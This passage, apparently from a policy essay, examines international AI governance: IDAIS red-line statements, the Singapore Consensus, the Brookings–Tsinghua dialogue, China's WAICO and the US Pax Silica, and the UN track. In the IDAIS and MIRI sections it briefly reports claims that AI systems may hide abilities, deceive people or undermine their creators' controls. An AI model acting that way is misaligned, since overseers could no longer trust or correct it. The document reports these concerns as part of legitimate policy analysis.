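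The ban on deception supports the other red lines, since a regulator cannot enforce a limit on an ability that a system can hide. To enforce them all, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. None of the 24 signatories worked for a leading American developer. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance.

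IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". It proposed that each country have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that an international body bring these authorities together. Before releasing a model above an agreed level of capability, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists. The statement also called for global funds to develop ways of verifying companies' and states' claims about their systems. Its 31 signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson, an official of Singapore's digital regulator, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

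When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They asked governments to require safety evaluations before and after release. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design and for red lines that outsiders could verify. Bowman was again among the 32 signatories, who also included a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the meeting took place on the sidelines of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which draws many Chinese officials and executives.

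The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned from AI that escapes control to people who misuse it. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement. The signatories predicted that within a year groups or individuals with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities, and warned that biological misuse was "not far behind". They wanted a legal compact, "rather than voluntary commitments alone", to set the capability level at which governments and developers must test a model and delay its release. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that all four founders took part.

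Experts have a better chance of leading governments on the new subject, criminal misuse of AI, than on a red line against self-improving AI. A red line would require the US and China each to restrain its own companies and trust that the other is doing the same. Both governments want to keep criminal gangs from being able to shut down their hospitals, and each can recognize that shared interest without trusting the other.

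After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their texts to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice they presented them to a group of policymakers. The executives in Beijing included Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. The organisers report that the Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is a polite response that commits nobody to anything and does not show whether any official position changed.

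Critics object that organisers invite people who already agree. The lists of signatories partly support this. Six people signed all four of the statements from 2023 to 2025, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement. A researcher who thinks that fears of losing control of AI are overblown has little reason to come. Some Chinese experts hold this view. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in 2025 that he did not think the current technical path would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks).

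The organisers wrote that the first IDAIS meeting aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments. They do not present IDAIS as a sample of scientific opinion. Haas's theory offers a further defence, because an epistemic community must share beliefs. Adler found that even the American arms controllers were an aggregation of factions, united against intellectual and policy rivals. A like-minded group can therefore influence governments, and agreement between Chinese and Western scientists is worth having when their governments distrust each other. Given the objection, however, an official should conclude from a statement only that some eminent scientists in China and the West share a worry, not that their profession does.

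### The Singapore Consensus and areas of mutual interest

The Singapore Consensus places lighter demands on governments than the IDAIS statements do. It lists the research questions that scientists from rival countries and companies consider most urgent. Singapore convened the first meeting in April 2025 and the second in May 2026. The latest edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, all in an individual capacity.

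The contributors come from a wider range of institutions than the IDAIS signatories, which partly answers the objection about selection. However, eight of the 14 steering committee members had signed at least one IDAIS statement.

This view holds that research on managing risks is often an area of "mutual interest". Companies and countries compete to build more capable systems, but they can agree on safety research and share much of what they learn with little or no harm to their competitive position. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a clear example. Once a developer releases one, nobody can recall it, and the people who misuse it may live anywhere. If a Chinese laboratory finds a reliable way to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen, Americans are safer too. The same is true of tests that still work when a model can distinguish them from ordinary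 use.

Casper and Mindermann exclude sensitive intellectual property from this argument, but it may be hard to separate from what can be shared. To measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, researchers need to know what useful help looks like, and a detailed test could itself be a guide to building one. Cooperation is easiest on methods that reveal little about the most capable systems or about weapons.

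The agenda divides the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society resilient when something goes wrong. The scientists made resilience a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on AI agents, systems that can act on their own. Its ten principles for managing the risks include giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

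With those principles the group moved from what scientists should study towards what companies should do, as one would expect if expert agreement helps bring about rules. But Casper and Mindermann concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Developers lacked sufficient incentives to use those methods, and further agreement among scientists cannot solve that problem by itself.

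### The International AI Safety Report

Negotiators also need some agreement about the facts. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular review of the science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition, was published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that governments had faced many questions about AI with little consensus on "the actual technical realities of the technology".

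Governments have a stake in the report but do not control it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. A government that dislikes a finding cannot have it removed, and it cannot easily dismiss the whole report as a rival's propaganda if it nominated one of the advisers. The UN's scientific panel now has a similar task.

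In an essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua cites the report on two dangers, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, on which she thinks Beijing and Washington should cooperate. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, from the American side of her dialogue, chose the same two when they spoke to Brookings in Geneva. They may have reached that view independently, but the report gives both sides a source that neither government wrote.

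The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the report that serves as the common evidence base, according to the newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), while China was among its backers. American negotiators can still use the report, but they are freer to reject its findings than if their government had endorsed it.

### Inside the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Most of the detailed work of expert diplomacy happens in private. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security is unusual because members of both teams have described at length how they conduct it, in Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

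The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. Xiao recalled that Brookings afterwards proposed a bilateral dialogue to the former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two teams held their first round that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race in which each side misread the other's intentions. They chose a two-country format because they believed norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and then reached other countries.

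Brookings reported that the teams have met in third countries, and by video during the pandemic, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026. They kept meeting during the two years after May 2024, when their governments held no official AI talks. That is a good argument for expert talks even if they never produce a treaty, since people in each country still had contacts in the other.

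Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, led the American team at the time of the webinar. Its members included Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. Xiao said the Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 experts. Not all of them attend every round, but they meet among themselves between rounds to follow new developments. An article on China-US Focus criticizes Track II talks on AI for including mostly foreign policy and military people and too few scientists and engineers. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at Geneva's Graduate Institute, also recommends inviting the engineers who develop models rather than companies' policy staff. This criticism applies less to a dialogue about military uses than to one about how to test a model.

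In the early rounds, each team wrote memos and sent them to the other in advance. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. He explained that a country may cut corners on safety if it believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead anyway. Once each team had read the other's account of these failures, that excuse was harder to make. The teams also agreed to publish nothing for the first few years and left time for dinners and private conversation.

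The teams soon found that they were using the same words for different things. In 2023 a working group began comparing terms for their glossary, encouraged by a list of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022 after a decade of work. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who joined the group, told the webinar that it had done more than try to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". The work was also "about understanding why we define things differently", China Daily reported her as saying.

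This is also how the teams answer the charge that such talks gather people who already agree. Participants who only wanted a joint statement could have adopted a vague definition. Schneider said the games had also exposed points on which the two sides disagreed or misunderstood each other.

Schneider's scenarios began as short written hypotheticals, some by the Americans and some by the Chinese. Each side chose subjects that reflected what it feared most. Later, mixed teams of Americans and Chinese played full games in person. Schneider hid which country had caused the accident in her scenarios, so participants had no national conduct to defend and had to think about how to stop an unintended crisis. Lu recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control, and that almost everyone kept returning to the need for human control.

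Participants in another US–China dialogue, which met in Thailand in May 2024, told DefenseScoop about a similar exercise. In their scenario, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, kills a pilot from the other because of a faulty algorithm. The players realised that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the government responsible had already adopted strict testing standards. A former senior US official said this was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group then drafted testing guidelines and considered how one country could trust another's investigation of an accident.

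How the experts' conclusions reach governments is the least visible part of the process. Nobody in the Brookings webinar explained how either team briefs its officials. Kahl only noted with pride that Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, which the experts had already agreed on. The Thailand group was more forthcoming about the American side. Its members arranged to report back afterwards to the Pentagon officials they had met before leaving. The former official could say only that "you hope the same thing happens" on the Chinese side.

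### How freely the participants speak

A more serious objection is that Chinese scholars may say only what their government allows. If so, an agreement between experts might amount to an agreement between some Americans and the Chinese state. Xiao's 2026 essay would not reassure a sceptic, since she calls on Washington to change its mindset and offers no criticism of Beijing. Chinese participants also have good reason to be careful when their government has not announced its position. Schneider said that the United States had published policies on the military use of AI, while the dialogue was still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

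There is some evidence of independence. At the webinar, Lu stressed that he was not speaking for China when he expressed doubts about artificial general intelligence, and Xiao said that Chinese experts argue fiercely about the subject. However, disagreeing about it is fairly safe compared with disagreeing about China's nuclear forces. In the Thailand group, a Chinese official made remarks that were very unlikely to have been approved in advance. During an earlier discussion of error rates, he suggested that a weapon might need to be only 75 per cent safe. When the Americans objected, he asked whether the harm was "One dead American?" The former US official thought he might have been joking.

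Edelman replies to sceptics that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and does not require the governments to trust each other. The deniability he values in unofficial talks may also help a cautious scholar, because an official can let her try out a proposal and disown it if it goes badly. The former official in the Thailand group assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and welcomed this because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver the American arguments faster.

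These replies make a good case that the talks are useful even when some participants are constrained. They fit less well with Haas's theory, in which an epistemic community is supposed to help a government work out what it wants. A scholar who repeats an approved position and reports back on the answer is doing a diplomat's work, with the advantage of deniability.

In the same collection as Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua fellow, suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect. Somebody would first have to decide which systems count, and he thinks Track II dialogues could begin that work. This would be a fairer test of the theory that governments follow expert dialogue, because experts would draw up a list before the two governments had agreed on one, and anyone could later compare it with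 what the governments accept.

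## The view that governments use forums for aims they already hold

The American participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are proud that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but the experts may have had little influence on that agreement. The United States had already declared the same policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and China had shown no wish to give a machine control of its missiles, so both presidents could endorse the principle without giving anything up.

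Some observers think that in most AI diplomacy, governments come to a forum with their aims already settled and use it to win support for them. In their view, the outcome reflects how much power each government has, and the discussion seldom changes anyone's position.

### Choosing the forum, the speakers and the text

On this view, governments pick forums whose members and agenda suit them, which political scientists call forum shopping. According to Huang in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, China prefers the United Nations because developing countries have more say there than in the G7 or the OECD. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 notes in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that, within the UN, China favours processes in which states make the decisions, rather than the Internet Governance Forum, where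 companies and campaigners also have a voice. A powerful government can also found its own forum if none of the existing ones suits it.

The government then sends the speakers it wants others to hear. Xi himself opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. At the UN's Global Dialogue, which had opened to all 193 member states less than two weeks earlier, the American speaker was a senior adviser from the White House science office, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

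Finally, the government signs agreements that don't bind it. In 2021 China endorsed a UNESCO text that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang points out that the text would have banned China's own practices, but it had no legal force, so Beijing could sign it and continue them.

A government benefits even more if the text restricts its rival more than itself. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in outer space. The draft would have let China keep ground-launched missiles like the one it had used to destroy one of its own satellites the year before. Few countries supported the treaty, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*.

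If this account is right, better papers and better chairing will make little difference. Anyone who wants a different result has to change what governments want or what they can do to each other. But the account can be made to fit any outcome. Its supporters can say that a government signed because the text required little of it, or refused because the forum did not suit it. The account is meaningful only if some outcome would prove it wrong. That would happen if a government accepted a burden at a forum that it had previously refused, and no election, new technology or outside pressure explained the change.

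### China's programme

China stated its main aims before most of today's forums existed. In a paper submitted in Geneva in November 2022, its Foreign Ministry asked for rules suited to "national conditions" and denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. The United States had sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China the month before.

Xi made a fuller programme of these points in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In Huang's account of it, China:

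- made national sovereignty a principle in its own right
- claimed an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI
- criticised "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures"
- proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control
- supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Basu (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, it has thirteen points, on subjects such as computing infrastructure, data standards and safety, and calls the UN the "main channel" for governance. The plan mainly emphasizes putting AI to use. Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, contrasts this with the American emphasis on inventing the most advanced systems. Wu, who works at Fudan University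 in Shanghai, supports much of the plan but writes that its promises of inclusion "lack operational substance". For example, the plan has no concrete mechanism for transferring technology fairly.

In his July 2026 speech, Xi again called for open cooperation, human control, respect for different civilisations and a central role for the UN. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a plain reference to American limits on technology exports. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and said China would open cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League.

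China repeatedly raised sovereignty, access to technology and the UN from 2023 to 2026, as one would expect if its aims came before the meetings. In July 2023, before the Bletchley summit or the first IDAIS meeting, its UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button". This suggests that China did not pick up the concern behind Xi's later warning about "loss of control" at either meeting. Scientists could still have persuaded Beijing earlier or by another route.

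### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when he presented the Action Plan. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance.

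The agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the Council can admit observers and set up working groups. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. Common standards could matter commercially because a company whose products already meet them has an advantage over its competitors.

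WAICO requires very little of its members. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that joining would not affect a country's work with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. Governments can therefore join without giving up anything they now do, so joining is poor evidence that they agree with China about how to govern AI.

SESEC lists 13 of the 29 founders in Asia (where it places Russia), ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two in Europe. The list contradicts experts at a private discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, who said that few African countries had taken part. The experts were right that no Western power had joined. The total reached 38 within about a month, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

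China uses other meetings to recruit members. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited more countries to join when he met ministers from the Mekong region in November, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026).

Basu expects Beijing to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. China has experience building agreement there. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution linking AI with development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also co-chair a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes AI capacity-building. WAICO's 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's membership, too few to carry a vote alone but a useful start.

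So far WAICO has done little besides sign up members. In early August it had not yet settled its leadership, and outsiders knew little about its funding. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun called this "taking the lead" and spoke of getting the organisation "up and running" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, called WAICO a "container" for work that China was already doing with individual countries. She thinks Chinese standards may spread more through the use of Chinese models than through documents.

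### The American programme

The Trump administration objects to global AI governance itself. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, said that many such bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them.

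The administration would rather sell American technology to other countries than set global rules. At the New Delhi summit, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips upwards. Basu criticises the Action Plan for offering little in international bodies beyond resistance to Chinese influence, but the plan does include a commercial programme to export complete packages of American hardware, models and software to allies.

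At home the administration relies mainly on voluntary arrangements with developers. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials use a classified process to decide which frontier models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

Tanner and colleagues note that the order never directly mentions testing. The only stated purpose of the 30 days is to identify which models the order covers. The Treasury and two security agencies are in charge, and the standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre has only an advisory role. That centre has separate agreements with five large developers to evaluate models before release, and it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect.

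American policy has changed direction since 2023, and forums explain little of this. The Biden administration promoted safety institutes and cooperation between them, and its successor dropped much of that approach after the 2024 election. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the June order came two months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with a strong ability to carry out cyberattacks, which heightened concern in both Washington and Beijing. The election and the new model explain these changes more simply than summit discussions do, and they are the best support for the view that power and events matter more than discussion.

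### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI systems and critical minerals. Its seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The declaration is non-binding. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

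In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements under Pax Silica, worth between $1 million and $50 million, using funds from an earlier semiconductor programme. They are meant to fund a digital system that would record where chips and minerals come from, so that trusted shipments pass through customs faster. Panama's ports and customs service are due to try it first. The project is modest, but it could give members a practical benefit that a declaration cannot.

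| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | China | United States |
| Legal form | Intergovernmental agreement, which China has ratified | Non-binding declaration |
| Signatories | 29 in July 2026, 38 by mid-August | 24 in June 2026, 25 by mid-August |
| Main subject | Access to AI, training, standards | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| What it can do | Take Council decisions, admit observers, form working groups | Coordinate members' policies, offer US grants |
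| Results by late 2026 | New members and China's ratification | A call for bids and plans for a trial in Panama |

In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, the experts described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. They spoke only a week after WAICO's signing, so new projects could still prove them wrong.

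Kazakhstan has joined both. This worries Washington, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments, including its own, that had signed a wider statement on the benefits of AI in June. In it, the department warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Officials had not sent the letter by mid-August, and the draft names neither China nor WAICO, according to The Next Web.

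A country with minerals to sell has good reason to accept invitations from both powers. Kazakhstan's double membership fits the view that every government, large or small, uses forums for its own ends, and slightly weakens the view that forums simply reflect what powerful governments want.

### Self-interest and sincerity in Beijing

The harshest critics think China talks of cooperation in order to catch up and export its political values. The Strategist, the journal of a think tank that Australia's defence department helps fund, quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore. He says China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and technical knowledge "because that is what it needs at this stage". Basu thinks that Beijing also wants global norms to match its authoritarian rules at home, and that development work helps make its state-centred approach look legitimate.

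China has clear economic motives. Shanghai's organisers announced 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases at the July conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Economist Alicia García Herrero argues in the CEIAS collection that Beijing wants freely downloadable models to become the world's default, which would reduce American companies' market share and prices. She adds that Chinese developers may struggle to profit from models they give away.

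The Strategist is less persuasive when it suggests that China's AI diplomacy could fail as the space treaty did. The treaty would have limited what countries could do in orbit, while WAICO offers training and demands almost nothing. Basu could still write in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but 28 other governments signed the agreement two months later.

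Others believe that Chinese leaders are truly worried about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by officials and scientists. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI also quotes Andrew Yao, a co-founder of IDAIS, warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

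MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners. Its list contains only encouraging quotations, and several come from scientists who don't speak for the government. Such statements are also easy to make. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China "human control" effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

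Domestic law is better evidence than speeches because companies have to follow it. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that categories of risk from the international scientific reports, such as misuse and malfunction, appear in Chinese AI law and have led to work on tracking them. Huang described an auditing system and a database of incidents in 2023, though he thought they were also meant to control information. Concern about safety can easily coexist with a wish to control information, since a party that worries about what citizens read also has good reason to fear a machine that nobody can control.

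China may soon face a choice with more at stake. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download their models. Restrictions would reduce the openness that makes China's offer attractive. Restricting only models that could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid would suggest sincere concern about safety, while a general ban would look more like an attempt to protect a commercial lead.

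Even if MIRI is right that China is sincere, this does little to refute the view that forums rarely change positions, because a government can arrive at a meeting with a sincere belief and leave with the same one. MIRI's evidence matters because it suggests that some of China's existing aims overlap with those of people in the West who want limits on dangerous AI.

### American motives

The United States also presents its interests as principles. Its representative at the UN Global Dialogue spoke of deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Basu notes that in the same year the United States left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and cut the State Department's digital diplomacy staff. Its stated aim for Pax Silica is secure supply, but Reuters reported that the United States also hoped to deprive China of resources by making countries choose sides.

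The commitment to voluntary arrangements also has limits. Three days after the June order, Trump told agencies in a signed memorandum to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The government also put the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 on hold. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats talking points to counter foreign fears of an American "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

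Some of the US government's concerns about China are reasonable. Basu mentions allegations that Chinese-built networks contain hidden access for spies, and warns that a Chinese AI model might censor political subjects wherever people use it. A government has grounds to ask who controls the technology it depends on, and after the events of summer 2026, it would be sensible to ask American suppliers the same question.

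Chinese state media accuse the United States of coercion. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, a *Global Times* article (Qi and Yin, 2026), calls the draft letter a zero-sum manoeuvre and describes China's approach as open. That description is fair on membership, since WAICO lets countries join rival groups. But this policy suits China, which is trying to win over countries that already work with the United States. American officials would reply that a secure supply chain has to exclude someone.

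### The risks of taking part

If governments use forums for their own ends, participants may end up serving those ends. Critics of dialogue with China worry most that participants will reveal sensitive knowledge. An engineer can give away a good deal without sharing model files, for example by explaining which safety method failed or how a company detects an attack. Gao includes this kind of technical knowledge in a list of what China wants. Organisers can reduce the risk by agreeing on topics in advance and keeping to published work, but these precautions make the talks less informative and are hard to apply to informal conversations, such as those over dinner.

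Attendance can also lend a host legitimacy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was at the WAICO signing, which let China present its organisation as a partner of the UN. Caster thinks Serbia also lent legitimacy by giving an early European endorsement to a body that he believes will promote an alternative to human-rights-based AI governance. A visiting professor lends much less prestige than a head of government, but hosts also like to publish lists of foreign speakers. The vice-mayor of Shanghai called the July conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI and one of the most influential gatherings in the field. The organisers counted representatives from 102 countries and international organisations.

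If critics refuse to attend, nobody in the room will object to the host's draft. Critics who do attend can limit the endorsement their presence implies by stating their disagreements openly and declining to sign the final text, provided that the host publishes what they said or lets them publish it.

Delay is harder to detect because a government can cause it without breaking a promise. A country that is behind could propose long talks, hoping its rival will hold back until they end. A country that is ahead could use the talks to put off binding rules by pointing to the next meeting whenever others demand regulation. Tanner and colleagues note the UN scientific panel's estimate that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. It should therefore double once or twice in the ten months between the first and second sessions of the Global Dialogue. Organisers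 could guard against delay by setting a deadline and asking governments to keep working on their own rules in the meantime. These conditions would also show whether a government wanted the talks to succeed.

Former American officials argue that talks are worth these risks because they reveal what the other side is doing. Jeannette Chu, who dealt with export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that Americans find out through talks where China is heading with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. She said the United States would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities if it refused to talk, "much less how to exploit it".

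Chu's argument should appeal to sceptics because it doesn't depend on goodwill or on any agreement. But Chinese participants can learn about American failures in the same way, and if both sides come looking for something to exploit, they will guard what they say and everyone will learn less. The United States may still gain more from an exchange, since it has published more about its military AI policy than China has. Americans can download a Chinese model and study it, but they can't learn from it what Chinese officials fear or how those officials would respond to an accident.

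This defence of talks also weakens the view that forums seldom change anything. Suppose American officials learn from a dialogue that their Chinese counterparts fear AI-enabled cyberattacks by criminals as much as they do. The Americans still aim to protect the United States, but they may now decide that working with China is a safer way to do it. A government can therefore join a forum for selfish reasons and still change its policy because of what it learns there.

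## The view that every country must take part and that access comes first

American and Chinese officials can learn what the other side fears through private dialogues, but most governments take no part in them and have no frontier developers to regulate. When rich countries and large companies meet to discuss AI, these governments hear about systems that others will build and write the rules for.

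Supporters of universal forums want every country to have a say in those rules. Many also argue that the pressing problem for most of the world is too little AI rather than too much. The Hong Kong conference also aimed to look beyond the United States and China, but the largest attempt to include every country is at the United Nations.

### The case for including everyone

Rules that suit the countries where developers work may not suit other countries. In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. A scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, and safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch it. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox"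 into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides, so a product that passes every safety test in English could still be dangerous in an Eritrean clinic.

Countries left out of making the rules also have less reason to enforce them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told a session in Geneva that developers may move their work to places with weaker oversight, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. And if thirty countries ban the distribution of a dangerous open-weight model but another country hosts the files, people in all of them can still get it.

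This argument is much weaker for training frontier models. The Panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. If the United States and China restrained their own developers, they would deal with most of the danger at that stage without needing other countries to agree. They would need other countries' help with problems after release, such as fraud, stolen models and accidents in hospitals.

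The argument that access comes first is based on how little access many countries have. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), 2.2 billion people are still offline. Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session at which Gill spoke, said that Africa attracted 3 per cent of the world's data-centre investment in 2024. For a health ministry that lacks reliable connections and trained staff, those shortages are more urgent than the risk of a model resisting shutdown.

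In the Panel's view, a country needs computing power, skilled people and officials who understand the technology, as well as an internet connection and a chatbot subscription. A country that relies on foreign models may gain the use of AI but lose control over standards and safeguards. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shutdown to executive discretion rather than any process set out in law. A hospital in Nairobi that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service, and the Kenyan government would have had no say.

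### How the UN track was built

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, agreeing to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Working out the details took most of another year. Governments began negotiating in January 2025, and the third draft, in June, made explicit that neither body would deal with military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

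Countries disagreed mainly about the panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries opposed any means for governments to influence it. Both positions are understandable, since governments that have never had much say in AI want some influence over the new body, but a panel that answers to governments is easier to dismiss.

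The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. It gave the Dialogue up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write the summary. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists seven subjects that the Dialogue can discuss but not make rules on, including safe systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source software and how well different countries' rules work together ("interoperability").

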